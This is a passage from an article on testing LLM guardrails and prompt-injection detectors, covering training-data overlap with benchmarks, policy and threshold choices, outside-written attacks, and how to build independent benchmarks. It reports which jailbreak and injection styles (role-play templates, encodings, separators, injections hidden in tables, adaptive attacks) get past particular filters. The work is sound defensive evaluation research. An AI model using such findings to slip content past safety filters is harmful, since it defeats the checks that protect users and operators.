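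*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, IBM Research, 2025) compared 15 defences, including IBM's own Granite Guardian. The researchers trained four simple classifiers on 18 datasets and kept nine other datasets to test on unfamiliar data. The table shows selected results, with the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, which is calculated from the published precision. Of the defences shown, only the first three were trained on the 18 datasets for this study.

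| Defence | Test items from the 18 datasets | The nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small language model | 96.3% / 0.4% | 91.0% / 2.9% |
| GPT-2, another small language model | 85.9% / 0.3% | 75.5% / 1.2% |
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% / 0.1% | 39.6% / under 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% / 1.9% | 94.4% / 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% / 0.8% | 49.7% / 2.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.7% / 0.6% | 55.1% / 1.5% |

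The DeBERTa classifier is competitive with far larger guardrails even on the nine unfamiliar datasets, although those contain only 376 attacks. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either the public datasets cover jailbreaks well enough for small classifiers to suffice, or LLM-based guardrails generalise better but the public data is too narrow to show it.

Which group of datasets is harder depends on the defence. Llama Guard 2 scored lower on the nine datasets than on the 18, while ProtectAI's classifier scored much higher. DeBERTa's advantage on the data it trained on is therefore 39 points when measured against ProtectAI, 8 against Granite Guardian and −18 against Llama Guard 2. The two groups contain different styles of attack, and the defences differ in which styles they catch. The most extreme example is a perplexity filter, which is designed to catch attacks with unreadable strings. It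 caught 9.1% of the attacks in the first group, which includes such strings, and about one of the 376 in the second.

False positive rates also vary between datasets. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to a prompt and checks whether the model still answers, often blocked harmless questions from BoolQ and XSTest. This weakness did not show up in its original evaluation.

### When the rivals have trained on the same data

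Pooling benchmarks doesn't help if the guardrails were trained on data from those benchmarks, and many were. For example, the training data for Roblox's guardrail includes prompts from WildGuard, Aegis and BeaverTails, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025).

*RealGuard* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) compares guardrails on 13,474 test examples. The paper's own guardrail starts from GuardReasoner, an existing model that writes out its reasoning before it decides, and both models were trained on data from WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. The test sets of those four collections supply 59% of the examples, so an average over all the examples is weak evidence of how either model would do on data from other sources.

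Shared training data can also hide an own-benchmark advantage. In the same results, WildGuard's advantage on the WildGuardTest prompts is about 13 points over Llama Guard 3 but about −4 points over the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. The other benchmarks here are HarmBench, OpenAI's moderation dataset and SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful requests. Because GuardReasoner was also trained on the matching training data, WildGuard's loss of the top score on its own test set doesn't show that the test set is neutral.

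A tester can sort the rivals into those known to have trained on the benchmark's training half, those known not to have, and those whose training data is secret. The guardrail's advantage over the second group is the most informative. The developer should also disclose overlap for its own guardrail. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* does this in the notes below its results, which include an overlap of at least 10.0% for one attack set and 3.2% for ToxicChat.

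### Policies, thresholds and prompts

Differences in policy can change the comparison substantially. Qwen3Guard has a strict setting, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and a loose one, which doesn't. In Liu and colleagues' results, switching the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose lowers its F1 on the Aegis prompts from 91.6% to 76.2% but raises it on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 68.4% to 81.2%. To check how much of a guardrail's advantage on its own benchmark comes from policy, a tester can repeat the comparison on only the items that all the policies treat the same way.

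The choice of setting can also change which guardrail scores higher. On the same prompts and three other benchmarks as before, WildGuard scores 2.9 points lower than Qwen3Guard in its strict setting and 3.3 points higher than Qwen3Guard in its loose setting. Copying a rival's scores from another paper settles this choice without testing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for instance, takes its Qwen3Guard scores from the Qwen team's report and uses only those for the strict setting.

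The choice of threshold can also bias the comparison. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for its own guardrail on prompts and 0.8 on responses. If developers tune their own guardrail's threshold for a benchmark and leave the rivals at their defaults, part of the lead comes from the tuning. When every guardrail gives scores, a fairer method is to set each threshold to produce the same false-positive rate on harmless text from an outside source. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which compares 19 guardrails on a dataset built from written safety policies, instead uses the guardrails' final labels and reports detection and false-positive rates along with F1, so readers can see whether a guardrail leads because it flags more of everything.

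An LLM-based guardrail can also do badly because the tester gave it the wrong instructions. Artificial Analysis ran each specialised model as its developers document and published the prompts. Some models, including ShieldGemma, need a written policy from the operator, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each such model or family and used it unchanged on all three datasets. The policy for ShieldGemma covers more than the four types of harm that Google advertises. A low score under that policy could mean that ShieldGemma is a poor guardrail, or only that it is poor at detecting types of harm Google didn't design it for.

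The largest apparent advantage in Choi and colleagues' results comes from this kind of mismatch. OpenAI's moderation service has an F1 of 79.0% on OpenAI's own dataset, level with Llama Guard 3, but only 9.6% on HarmBench and 25.4% on ToxicChat. With HarmBench, ToxicChat and XSTest as the other benchmarks, its own-benchmark advantage over Llama Guard 3 is 49 points. But the same calculation gives 43 points for Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic comments that has no connection to OpenAI's dataset. Both tools look for offensive content, which is common in OpenAI's dataset, whereas HarmBench requests can be worded politely.

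Repeating the calculation for a guardrail of the same type with no connection to the benchmark is an easy way to check for an own-benchmark advantage. In this case, that leaves about 6 of the 49 points that OpenAI's connection to the dataset could explain.

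## How to test with attacks the developer did not write

The comparisons so far use existing datasets, and a guardrail may have been trained on any of them. A stronger test uses attacks that people outside the development team write after the guardrail is finished. This takes more work than testing on public data, and the result can still be misleading, because a lower detection rate on new attacks has several possible causes.

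### Running the test

The outside writers need to know which requests the guardrail should block and whether it reads user messages, tool outputs or both. They shouldn't see its patterns, training data or existing benchmark. They then write new attacks for every attack family, including those the developer's benchmark already covers. Without new attacks from those families, nobody can tell whether a drop in the detection rate comes from a different mix of families or from differences between the attacks within a family.

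Each attack needs a harmless counterpart with the same topic, length and format. If the attack is an invoice with a hidden instruction to the AI, the counterpart could be an invoice with an ordinary instruction to the accounts department. If a guardrail flags both, it is reacting to something they share.

At least two people then label every item under the guardrail's written policy, without seeing the writer's intended label or any guardrail's decision. Items they disagree on are worth reporting separately, because it is hard to call a guardrail's decision wrong when careful people can't agree on the right one.

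An LLM used to write test attacks should be unrelated to the guardrails being tested. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test of 33 guardrails and general-purpose LLMs, used an uncensored Mistral model to write about a third of its harmful prompts. A small Mistral model tested as a guardrail caught 97% of all the harmful prompts and came first by a wide margin. After a different model reworded the generated prompts, the small Mistral model's rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially.

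Each guardrail should run in the format its developer documents, at a threshold fixed beforehand. The format can greatly affect accuracy. Young (2025) tried seven prompt templates on ShieldGemma-2B in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. General-purpose LLMs have no documented format for use as guardrails, and no single prompt suits them all. In a trial by Waibl and colleagues, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

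The last step is to compare detection rates between the two test sets, one attack family at a time, and to report false positives separately. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 attacks from the family in each set.

### Ten guardrails on 145 new prompts

Young tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Many of the new prompts present a request as academic research or company business, and others appeal to sympathy. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

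These figures are accuracies, though, and the two parts of the test contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The rows of the paper's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, because they include 100 extra harmless ones. The paper's other totals fit if the public part has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The new part has 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts. A filter that allowed everything would therefore be right about 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones. Its accuracy would drop by about 32 points between the two parts, although its detection rate would be zero on both.

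The paper doesn't give separate detection rates for the two parts, but its other figures confine them to narrow ranges. Qwen3Guard was right about 767 of all 935 harmful prompts and about 49 of the 145 new prompts. Anywhere from none to ten of those 49 could be harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the new attacks. That leaves between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The same calculation works for seven other guardrails:

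| Guardrail | Published drop in accuracy (points) | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new | Drop in detection rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
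| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |

(WildGuard is missing because its published figures don't quite agree with one another. The paper gives no split for the tenth guardrail, a community version of Llama Guard.)

Qwen3Guard's score drops on both measures. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop nearly disappears when only attacks are counted, because it catches about a fifth of them in both parts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises well only in the sense that it catches half of the attacks in both parts, and it wrongly flags a third of the harmless prompts. A guardrail that flagged prompts at random would show no drop, so the size of the drop is a poor way to choose between guardrails. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B catches more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard, but that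 lead has to be weighed against its much higher error rate on harmless prompts.

Some of the errors may also come from how the guardrails were prompted. Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the user's request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of cases, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Young treats this as a new kind of jailbreak, and it would be a serious failure in use. But when Waibl and colleagues used Nemotron's native input format, it returned a verdict on all 1,400 of their prompts and caught 87.6% of the harmful ones. Their prompts were plain requests, whereas Young's included many jailbreaks, so the format may be only part of the explanation.

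### Did Qwen3Guard memorise the public prompts?

Young concedes that the drop doesn't prove contamination, and results from Waibl and colleagues make contamination unlikely to be the main cause. Qwen3Guard-8B caught most of their new harmful prompts, which it couldn't have done if it had only memorised public ones. They took 420 of their 1,100 harmful prompts from existing datasets, wrote 300 by hand and generated the other 380 with an LLM. In its strict setting, the guardrail caught 94.9% of the 1,100 and flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. Even if all 56 misses were among the 680 new prompts, it caught about 92% of those. In its loose setting, it caught 82.3% overall and therefore at least 71% of the new ones.

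Public prompts can also be hard for guardrails to classify. In Young's error analysis, the guardrails got about 57% of their decisions wrong on one public jailbreak collection and about 55% on another. Error rates on JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts are plain requests, were between 9% and 28%.

A difference in policy could explain much more. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, but Young's new prompts include many. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the return deadline because of a death in the family. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The second is one of ten "boundary cases". The paper reports that the guardrails wrongly allowed 87.8% of these, so nearly all ten must have been labeled as attacks. A guardrail for harmful content would normally allow both requests, and arguably it should. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels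 (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which shows that they shared a policy but not that Qwen3Guard applies the same one.

Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", adds to the doubt. Young mentions only "safe" and "unsafe" when describing how the software read the answers. If the software didn't count "controversial" as a detection, the drop would look larger than in the strict setting, because borderline requests are the most likely to get that label.

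The attack styles also differ. Requests framed as research or business make up 75 of the 135 new attacks, while most of the public attacks are jailbreak templates. Because the families hardly overlap, the comparison can't separate the effect of the attack mix from the effect of item difficulty. Several of the new families have only ten prompts, too few to compare on their own. If a guardrail catches two out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 6% to 51%.

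Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. This is the reverse of the developer's bias, since someone trying to expose weaknesses tends to write attacks that the guardrail misses. Neither Young's detection rate nor the developer's is therefore a neutral estimate of what an operator will see.

Memorisation could still explain part of Qwen3Guard's drop, but the differences in policy and style explain it at least as well. A low-effort way to narrow down the cause would be to relabel the 135 new attacks under Qwen3Guard's written policy and recalculate the detection rate on those that still count as attacks.

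### Separating harm from jailbreak style

A test can avoid some of this confusion by varying one thing at a time. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced a version of the BELLS benchmark that varies the harmfulness of a request separately from its style. They started with 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and turned them into more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Most versions put the prompt in a story or role-play template, some disguise it with an encoding, and an attacking LLM refined the rest over several rounds.

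| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmful requests in jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4 with a short prompt | 86.6% | 86.8% |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the two column headings the wrong way round. The order above agrees with its separate results for each type of harm, which cover plain requests only.)

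LLM Guard and Prompt Guard let almost every harmful request through unless it comes with a jailbreak. Both are built to detect jailbreaks and injections, so plain requests are arguably outside their scope, though this would be a bad result for a content filter. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the study, the BELLS team replies that a filter in real use has to handle a wide range of threats. That is a fair point for an operator who plans to install only one filter, but it doesn't show that these two are bad at detecting jailbreaks and injections.

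Harmless requests inside jailbreaks are a better test of that, because a detector can't excuse its errors there by saying that the content is somebody else's job. According to the post, the filters flag even a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it arrives in a jailbreak template. Waibl and colleagues measured this on a larger scale by applying the same jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

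| System | Harmful requests in jailbreaks, flagged | Harmless requests in jailbreaks, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| PIGuard | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with a short prompt | 84.4% | 7.8% |

LLM Guard and PIGuard flag harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate, so they must be responding to the jailbreak rather than the request inside it. Whether this is a fault depends on the policy. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless request in a jailbreak as harmless, which makes the 56.6% a false-positive rate. An operator who wants to stop every attempted jailbreak would count the same flags as correct. Reporting both columns lets readers apply their own policy. The detection rate alone would make it look as if LLM Guard recognises harm about half the time.

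The 2025 study concluded that general-purpose LLMs are better guardrails than specialised filters, though GPT-4 did the first round of labelling, which may have helped it slightly, according to the paper. The 2026 test had more mixed results. On plain harmful requests, Qwen3Guard scored 94.9% and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 93.5%, which is not a significant difference. On two sets of prompt injections, Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and PIGuard 92.1%, while no general-purpose LLM caught more than 69.2%. But the injection test put the LLMs at a disadvantage, because their prompt asked whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection.

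### A score of zero outside the detector's purpose

*GuardNet* reports the largest drop in F1. ProtectAI's classifier scored 1.000 on the paper's 50 LLM-written prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, the set of requests in JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* interprets this as evidence of memorisation, because an LLM that writes attacks may reproduce well-known ones that were in the classifier's training data.

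But JBB-Behaviors consists of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the harmful ones ask for harmful content directly, without injections. A perfect injection detector could therefore score zero on this set, as with the plain harmful requests in Fomin's study. This makes the drop very weak evidence of memorisation. The tester could check for memorisation with new injections similar to those among the 50 prompts.

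The F1 score of zero is also odd. The paper describes it as the best F1 over a range of thresholds, yet flagging all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.667. The range evidently didn't include thresholds low enough to flag every prompt. The classifier's AUC of 0.600 is a little better than guessing, so its scores contain some information about which requests are harmful.

GuardNet's own F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.714 on the same two sets. At 0.714, it catches 85% of the harmful requests and flags 53% of the harmless ones, which is only slightly better than flagging everything. Part of the earlier 0.92 comes from the choice of threshold, since F1 on the 50 prompts was about 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5. The data pool for one of GuardNet's three networks also included BeaverTails, which gave it some preparation for this kind of content that an injection detector would lack.

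### Varying the task, the attack and the document

Even a test that stays within a detector's purpose can be too narrow. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, break a contaminated text into the original data $x$, a separator $z$ and an injected prompt $p$. The separator is whatever the attacker puts in between to make the model switch tasks, such as a false statement that the first task is complete. If $D$ is 1 when the detector flags a text and 0 otherwise, the detection rate for one kind of separator is

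$$R_z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(x_i \,\|\, z \,\|\, p_i),$$

where the double bars mean that one piece of text follows another. A test can vary all three parts. A detector may recognise an injected translation task in a product review but miss the same task in a news article, or miss it when the separator changes.

Jia and colleagues found that evaluations of several defences had relied mainly on a single injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase. Those defences were retrained LLMs rather than separate guardrails, but a guardrail's test set can have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues suggest using collections with many tasks, such as OpenPromptInjection. It has seven, including summarising text, correcting grammar and detecting spam. Pairing each of the seven as the original task with each as the injected task would give 49 combinations.

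Jia and colleagues used more varied tests and found that two detectors, Attention Tracker and Meta's PromptGuard, were weaker than their published results suggested. Attention Tracker looks for signs that a model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to an injected one. Both detectors missed existing attacks in some settings and did much worse against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs to get past a specific defence. High AUCs often came with many misses or false alarms.

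Jia and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one success. If a guardrail catches each of five versions of an attack 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, at least one version gets through 41% of the time. Misses usually aren't independent, so the true figure will differ, but it makes sense to report the detection rate for the worst attack family along with the average.

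The kind of document that contains an attack can affect detection as much as the attack itself. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post from Mozilla.ai, tests ten injection detectors on two parts of BIPIA, one with attacks in emails and one with attacks in tables. Both tests use the same harmless prompts. The table shows five of the detectors, with false-positive rates calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

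| Detector | Attacks in emails caught | Attacks in tables caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | 1% |

Sentinel would look like a good choice to anyone who tested it only on emails. Its sharp drop in detection on tables is harder to excuse than ProtectAI's zero on JBB-Behaviors, because Sentinel is meant to catch injections.

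The post recommends PIGuard as the only detector that did well on both parts. But Liu's audit found that PIGuard's training data included part of BIPIA. So although Mozilla.ai had no stake in the result, its test wasn't independent of PIGuard, and the high rates aren't evidence about unseen attacks. The test also can't show an operator how often a detector would flag an ordinary email, because its harmless prompts are chat messages from WildGuard's dataset, not clean emails and tables.

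Mozilla.ai also asked two LLM judges to spot faulty function calls, a task that neither was built for. One of them, FlowJudge, had an F1 of 0.5 in each of three runs, but the runs agreed only weakly on individual cases, with a kappa of 0.26 or 0.27. Anyone who tests an LLM-based guardrail should therefore run it more than once and compare its decisions on individual cases as well as its overall scores.

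### Finding the cause of a drop

A guardrail's detection rate can fall on new attacks for four main reasons. The guardrail may have seen the old items in training. Its training may not have covered the new attack families. The new items may be harder for every guardrail, or they may be labeled under a policy that differs from the guardrail's. Each cause would produce a different result in a follow-up test.

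| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Training overlap | Have outsiders reword the old attacks, keeping their meaning and style | The rate falls on the reworded versions |
| Narrow coverage | Compare new items from old families with items from new families | The rate falls only in the new families |
| Harder items | Run rival guardrails, and ask people to label the items | Rivals fall by a similar amount, and people make more errors or disagree more |
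| Different policy | Relabel the new items under the guardrail's own policy | Most of the drop disappears |

Relabelling should come first, because it takes little work and needs no new runs if the tester has saved every decision. It also keeps people from spending time explaining "missed attacks" that the guardrail was right to allow.

The rewording test should include all the old attacks, or a random sample of them. If the tester picks only attacks that the guardrail caught, its detection rate starts at 100% and can only fall, even without memorisation. Some rewordings will also be clearer or vaguer than the originals, so the tester should run both versions on rival guardrails that haven't trained on the old attacks. The result points to memorisation only if the guardrail's detection rate falls more than its rivals' rates do.

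This test is still needed after finding an overlap between training and benchmark data, because the overlap may not improve detection. PIGuard, for instance, had trained on most of InjecAgent's attacks but showed no visible benefit when those attacks appeared inside tool outputs.

Narrow coverage and harder items are the most difficult to tell apart, because an unfamiliar attack is almost by definition hard for a guardrail. Comparing the guardrail with its rivals helps only if some of them have trained on the new family of attacks. If those rivals catch the attacks and the others don't, the attacks aren't inherently hard. A developer can get a clearer answer by adding a few hundred attacks from the new family to the training data, then testing on attacks from the same family by a different writer. A large improvement means the guardrail lacked examples. If the detection rate hardly changes,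 the guardrail may be too small for the task or may need to see more of the conversation than a single message.

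## How to build a more independent benchmark

A batch of new attacks from outsiders can be enough to answer one question about one guardrail, but a benchmark has to serve many teams, some of which will test guardrails that didn't exist when its builders started work. Hardly any benchmark is independent in every respect, so it helps to assess separately the independence of its authors, funding, threat list, data sources and labels, and to ask what its builders knew about the guardrail.

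### What a benchmark can be independent of

A guardrail developer that builds a benchmark can still take the threat list from outside sources. White Circle, the company behind *CircleGuardBench*, based its 17 categories of harm on those of OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, and added harmful queries from real chatbot users and from HarmBench. But it released the leaderboard alongside two guardrails of its own, which it describes as better than ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics. White Circle also chose the scoring formula, which multiplies several F1 scores and then applies a penalty for slowness, so that a perfect guardrail that takes too long gets at most 0.7. Operators care about speed, but a company that knows how fast its own models are is badly placed to choose the size of the penalty.

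Funding is another possible source of bias. Artificial Analysis made its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and included four families of NVIDIA models. It says it did the analysis independently but doesn't say who paid for it. NVIDIA wrote none of the three datasets, and Artificial Analysis published every prompt, so NVIDIA would have had few ways to change the results of individual models. It could have had more influence over the choice of datasets, competing models and headline metric. There is no sign that this happened, but a reader could check whether NVIDIA's models do equally well on each dataset.

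A benchmark's builders may know some of the guardrails they test much better than others, and that knowledge can bias the benchmark for or against a guardrail. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors, three that they had trained on the benchmark's own training split and four from elsewhere. They compared detectors only within groups, partly because the groups' thresholds came from different procedures.

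A benchmark can therefore be independent of one guardrail but not of another. *Poly-Guard* comes from researchers at universities and at Virtue AI, a company that sells guardrails. It compares 19 guardrails, none of them a Virtue AI product, so the company has no entry of its own to favour. If Virtue AI later advertised its guardrail's score on Poly-Guard, the dataset would be a co-developed benchmark for that guardrail.

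Commercial testing laboratories are independent in a more familiar sense, because they sell tests rather than guardrails. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing products that filter LLM inputs and outputs. The table compares all five projects.

| Benchmark | Builders | Source of the threat list | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CircleGuardBench* | A guardrail company | Other companies' moderation categories, user queries, HarmBench | An automated search by LLMs |
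| *Poly-Guard* | Universities and a guardrail company | Over 150 published policies | LLMs with weak safety training |
| *PIDS-Bench* | Two university researchers | Six kinds of injection | Outside collections and synthetic text |
| Artificial Analysis | A testing company, with NVIDIA | Three existing datasets | The same datasets |
| SecureIQLab | A testing laboratory | OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications | The laboratory's scripts and testers |

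### The steps, and the bias that each one reduces

The order matters, because the early decisions are hard to make fairly once somebody has seen a score.

| Step | Bias it reduces |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the threat list from policies, incidents or traffic | The test lacks the attacks that the guardrail's developers overlooked |
| 2. Fix the attack families and their shares before running any guardrail | The mix suits one guardrail |
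| 3. Use several sources and authors | One template or writing style gives the answers away |
| 4. Include hard harmless items | Easy ones allow a low threshold |
| 5. Label blind | The labels follow a guardrail's policy or its mistakes |
| 6. Keep part of the set private | Developers train on the test items |
| 7. Freeze the thresholds | Somebody fits the operating point to the test set |
| 8. Publish versions and renew the items | Guardrails adapt to an old set, or all score near 100% |

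A developer can take all of these steps alone except the third, which needs outsiders. But if the developer also labels the items and holds the private part, readers have to trust the developer a lot.

### Where the threats come from

Published policies are a convenient source because they record what organisations forbid, whether or not any guardrail can detect it. The Poly-Guard team built an LLM agent that searched websites for safety policies and followed their links and cross-references. GPT-4o then extracted over 1,000 rules from the documents and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories. The policies cover eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media.

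This threat list is independent of most guardrails, and some of them do badly on it. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 12.7% of the harmful items about messaging platforms and none of those about finance. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the cybersecurity items but only 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act. There is little reason for a general content filter to cover the EU AI Act, so the 3.8% matters mainly to operators who need a guardrail for legal compliance, and an operator who only runs a forum can ignore it.

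A builder needs incidents or traffic to learn what attackers actually do, because policies don't show it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how the security company Sangfor collects them. Its in-house defenders gather new jailbreak techniques from customer reports, their own simulated attacks, recent papers and security forums. They describe each technique and attach at least 30 examples.

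Harmful topics that nobody has named yet are harder to find. Sangfor's software converts each conversation $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$ and measures how far it lies from the ten most similar items in the guardrail's training data, $N(x)$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr).$$

To set the cut-off, the software calculates the same score for every training item against the rest of the training data and takes the 99th percentile. It groups the conversations above the cut-off by similarity, and people review any group of at least 30 conversations. A group may be a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise.

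Sangfor uses this method to improve one guardrail, so the search starts from that guardrail's gaps. A test set made this way would be biased against the version whose gaps supplied the threats and in favour of the next version, because Sangfor creates about 4,000 training samples for each new threat. On six such threats, Sangfor's updated guardrail, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat rivals with up to 9 billion that had not been updated. This is good evidence that frequent updates help, but weak evidence about which guardrail would do best on a seventh threat. A benchmark builder could keep the method and remove much of the bias by using traffic from several operators and measuring distance from the benchmark's existing items instead. Sangfor has released nine test sets for the six threats, so others can run their own guardrails on them.

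### Fixing the mix before anyone sees a score

The invented guardrail from earlier detects 98%, 95%, 40% and 30% of attacks in four families. Even if every family had to make up between 10% and 40% of the benchmark, the builder could get any overall rate from 47% to 84% by choosing the shares. The builder gives up this freedom by listing the families and their shares in a dated plan before anyone runs a guardrail. Medical researchers do much the same when they register a trial's main outcome in advance.

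It is better to write a similar number of items for every attack family, so that none is too small to measure, and apply the planned shares when calculating the overall rate. With about 140 attacks in a family and a detection rate near 90%, the 95% margin of error for that family is about five percentage points. Readers who expect a different mix of attacks can apply their own shares without relying on a handful of items for any family.

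The planned shares will still be somewhat arbitrary, but readers at least know that nobody chose them to flatter a guardrail.

### Several sources, especially for the harmless items

The best evidence that the source of test items matters comes from the harmless half of *PIDS-Bench*. To collect harmless prompts that resemble injections, Shire and Kim curated some themselves and took others from public text collections, keeping only texts on subjects close to security. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of the public texts.

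To fix this, Shire and Kim added similar harmless prompts to the training data. This removed nearly all the false positives on the curated prompts but left most of those on the public texts, and adding more prompts of the same kind didn't help. If the benchmark had contained only curated prompts, the fix would have looked like a complete success.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public texts. None of their three trained detectors had one, although they trained each fine-tuned model five times from different random starting points. The lowest false-positive rates they reached were about 23%, 24% and 28%.

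These rates are not forecasts for ordinary traffic, because Shire and Kim deliberately collected texts that a detector might mistake for attacks. They attribute more of the false positives to the texts' injection-like structure than to their source, which has a smaller effect of its own. They haven't tested whether training on texts from the same public collections would fix the problem.

*Poly-Guard* made its harmless items hard to classify by pairing them with harmful ones. It prompted an LLM to write a text that breaks a particular rule, then to rewrite the text to comply with the rule while keeping the topic. The table shows results for three guardrails on items about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published F1 and detection rates, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

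| Guardrail | Harmful GDPR items flagged | Harmless GDPR items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90.2% | about 81% |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 84.9% | about 23% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 52.9% | about 55% |

WildGuard has the highest detection rate of all 19 guardrails on these items, but it seems to flag almost anything about personal data. Llama Guard 3 does no better than chance. Neither weakness would necessarily show if the harmless items were greetings and quiz questions. The same approach works for related problems. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI models produce many false positives on an Amazon benchmark that mixes real software vulnerabilities with safe code that looks risky.

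Poly-Guard's weakness is that nearly everything went through one pipeline. LLMs wrote both the harmful and the harmless items, so a guardrail trained on similar output may recognise the style. GPT-4o extracted the rules and also runs one of the 19 guardrails. That guardrail has the best F1 in three of the twelve result columns, all three on social media, while IBM's Granite Guardian models lead in seven. Any advantage from using GPT-4o on both sides therefore can't be large enough to decide the whole comparison.

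Attacks for every family should also come from two or three people, and the builder should publish the detection rate for each writer. If each family has its own single writer, nobody can tell how much of its detection rate is due to the difficulty of the family and how much to the writer's habits. If a guardrail catches 95% of one writer's role-play jailbreaks, 85% of another's and 60% of a third's, the average of 80% depends heavily on whom the builder happened to hire. A margin of error calculated only from the number of items would not account for this variation.

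### Labels that work for more than one guardrail

Blind labelling stops a guardrail's decisions from influencing the labels, but it doesn't settle which policy the labels should follow. That matters more for a benchmark than for a one-off test, because people will use a benchmark to test guardrails with conflicting policies. One solution is for labellers to record facts about each item instead of a verdict, such as whether the text contains an instruction to the model, asks for harmful content, or uses a jailbreak template. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt and one who only wants to block harmful requests could then each calculate a detection rate for their own policy from the same labels.

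This takes more work, and some facts, such as whether something is harmful, are as debatable as verdicts. The builder also has to decide what to do when labellers disagree. White Circle used three LLMs to judge each response in *CircleGuardBench* and removed the responses on which they disagreed. This gives cleaner labels but probably also removes many of the hardest cases. Reporting the disputed items separately would keep them.

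### Private items, frozen thresholds and new versions

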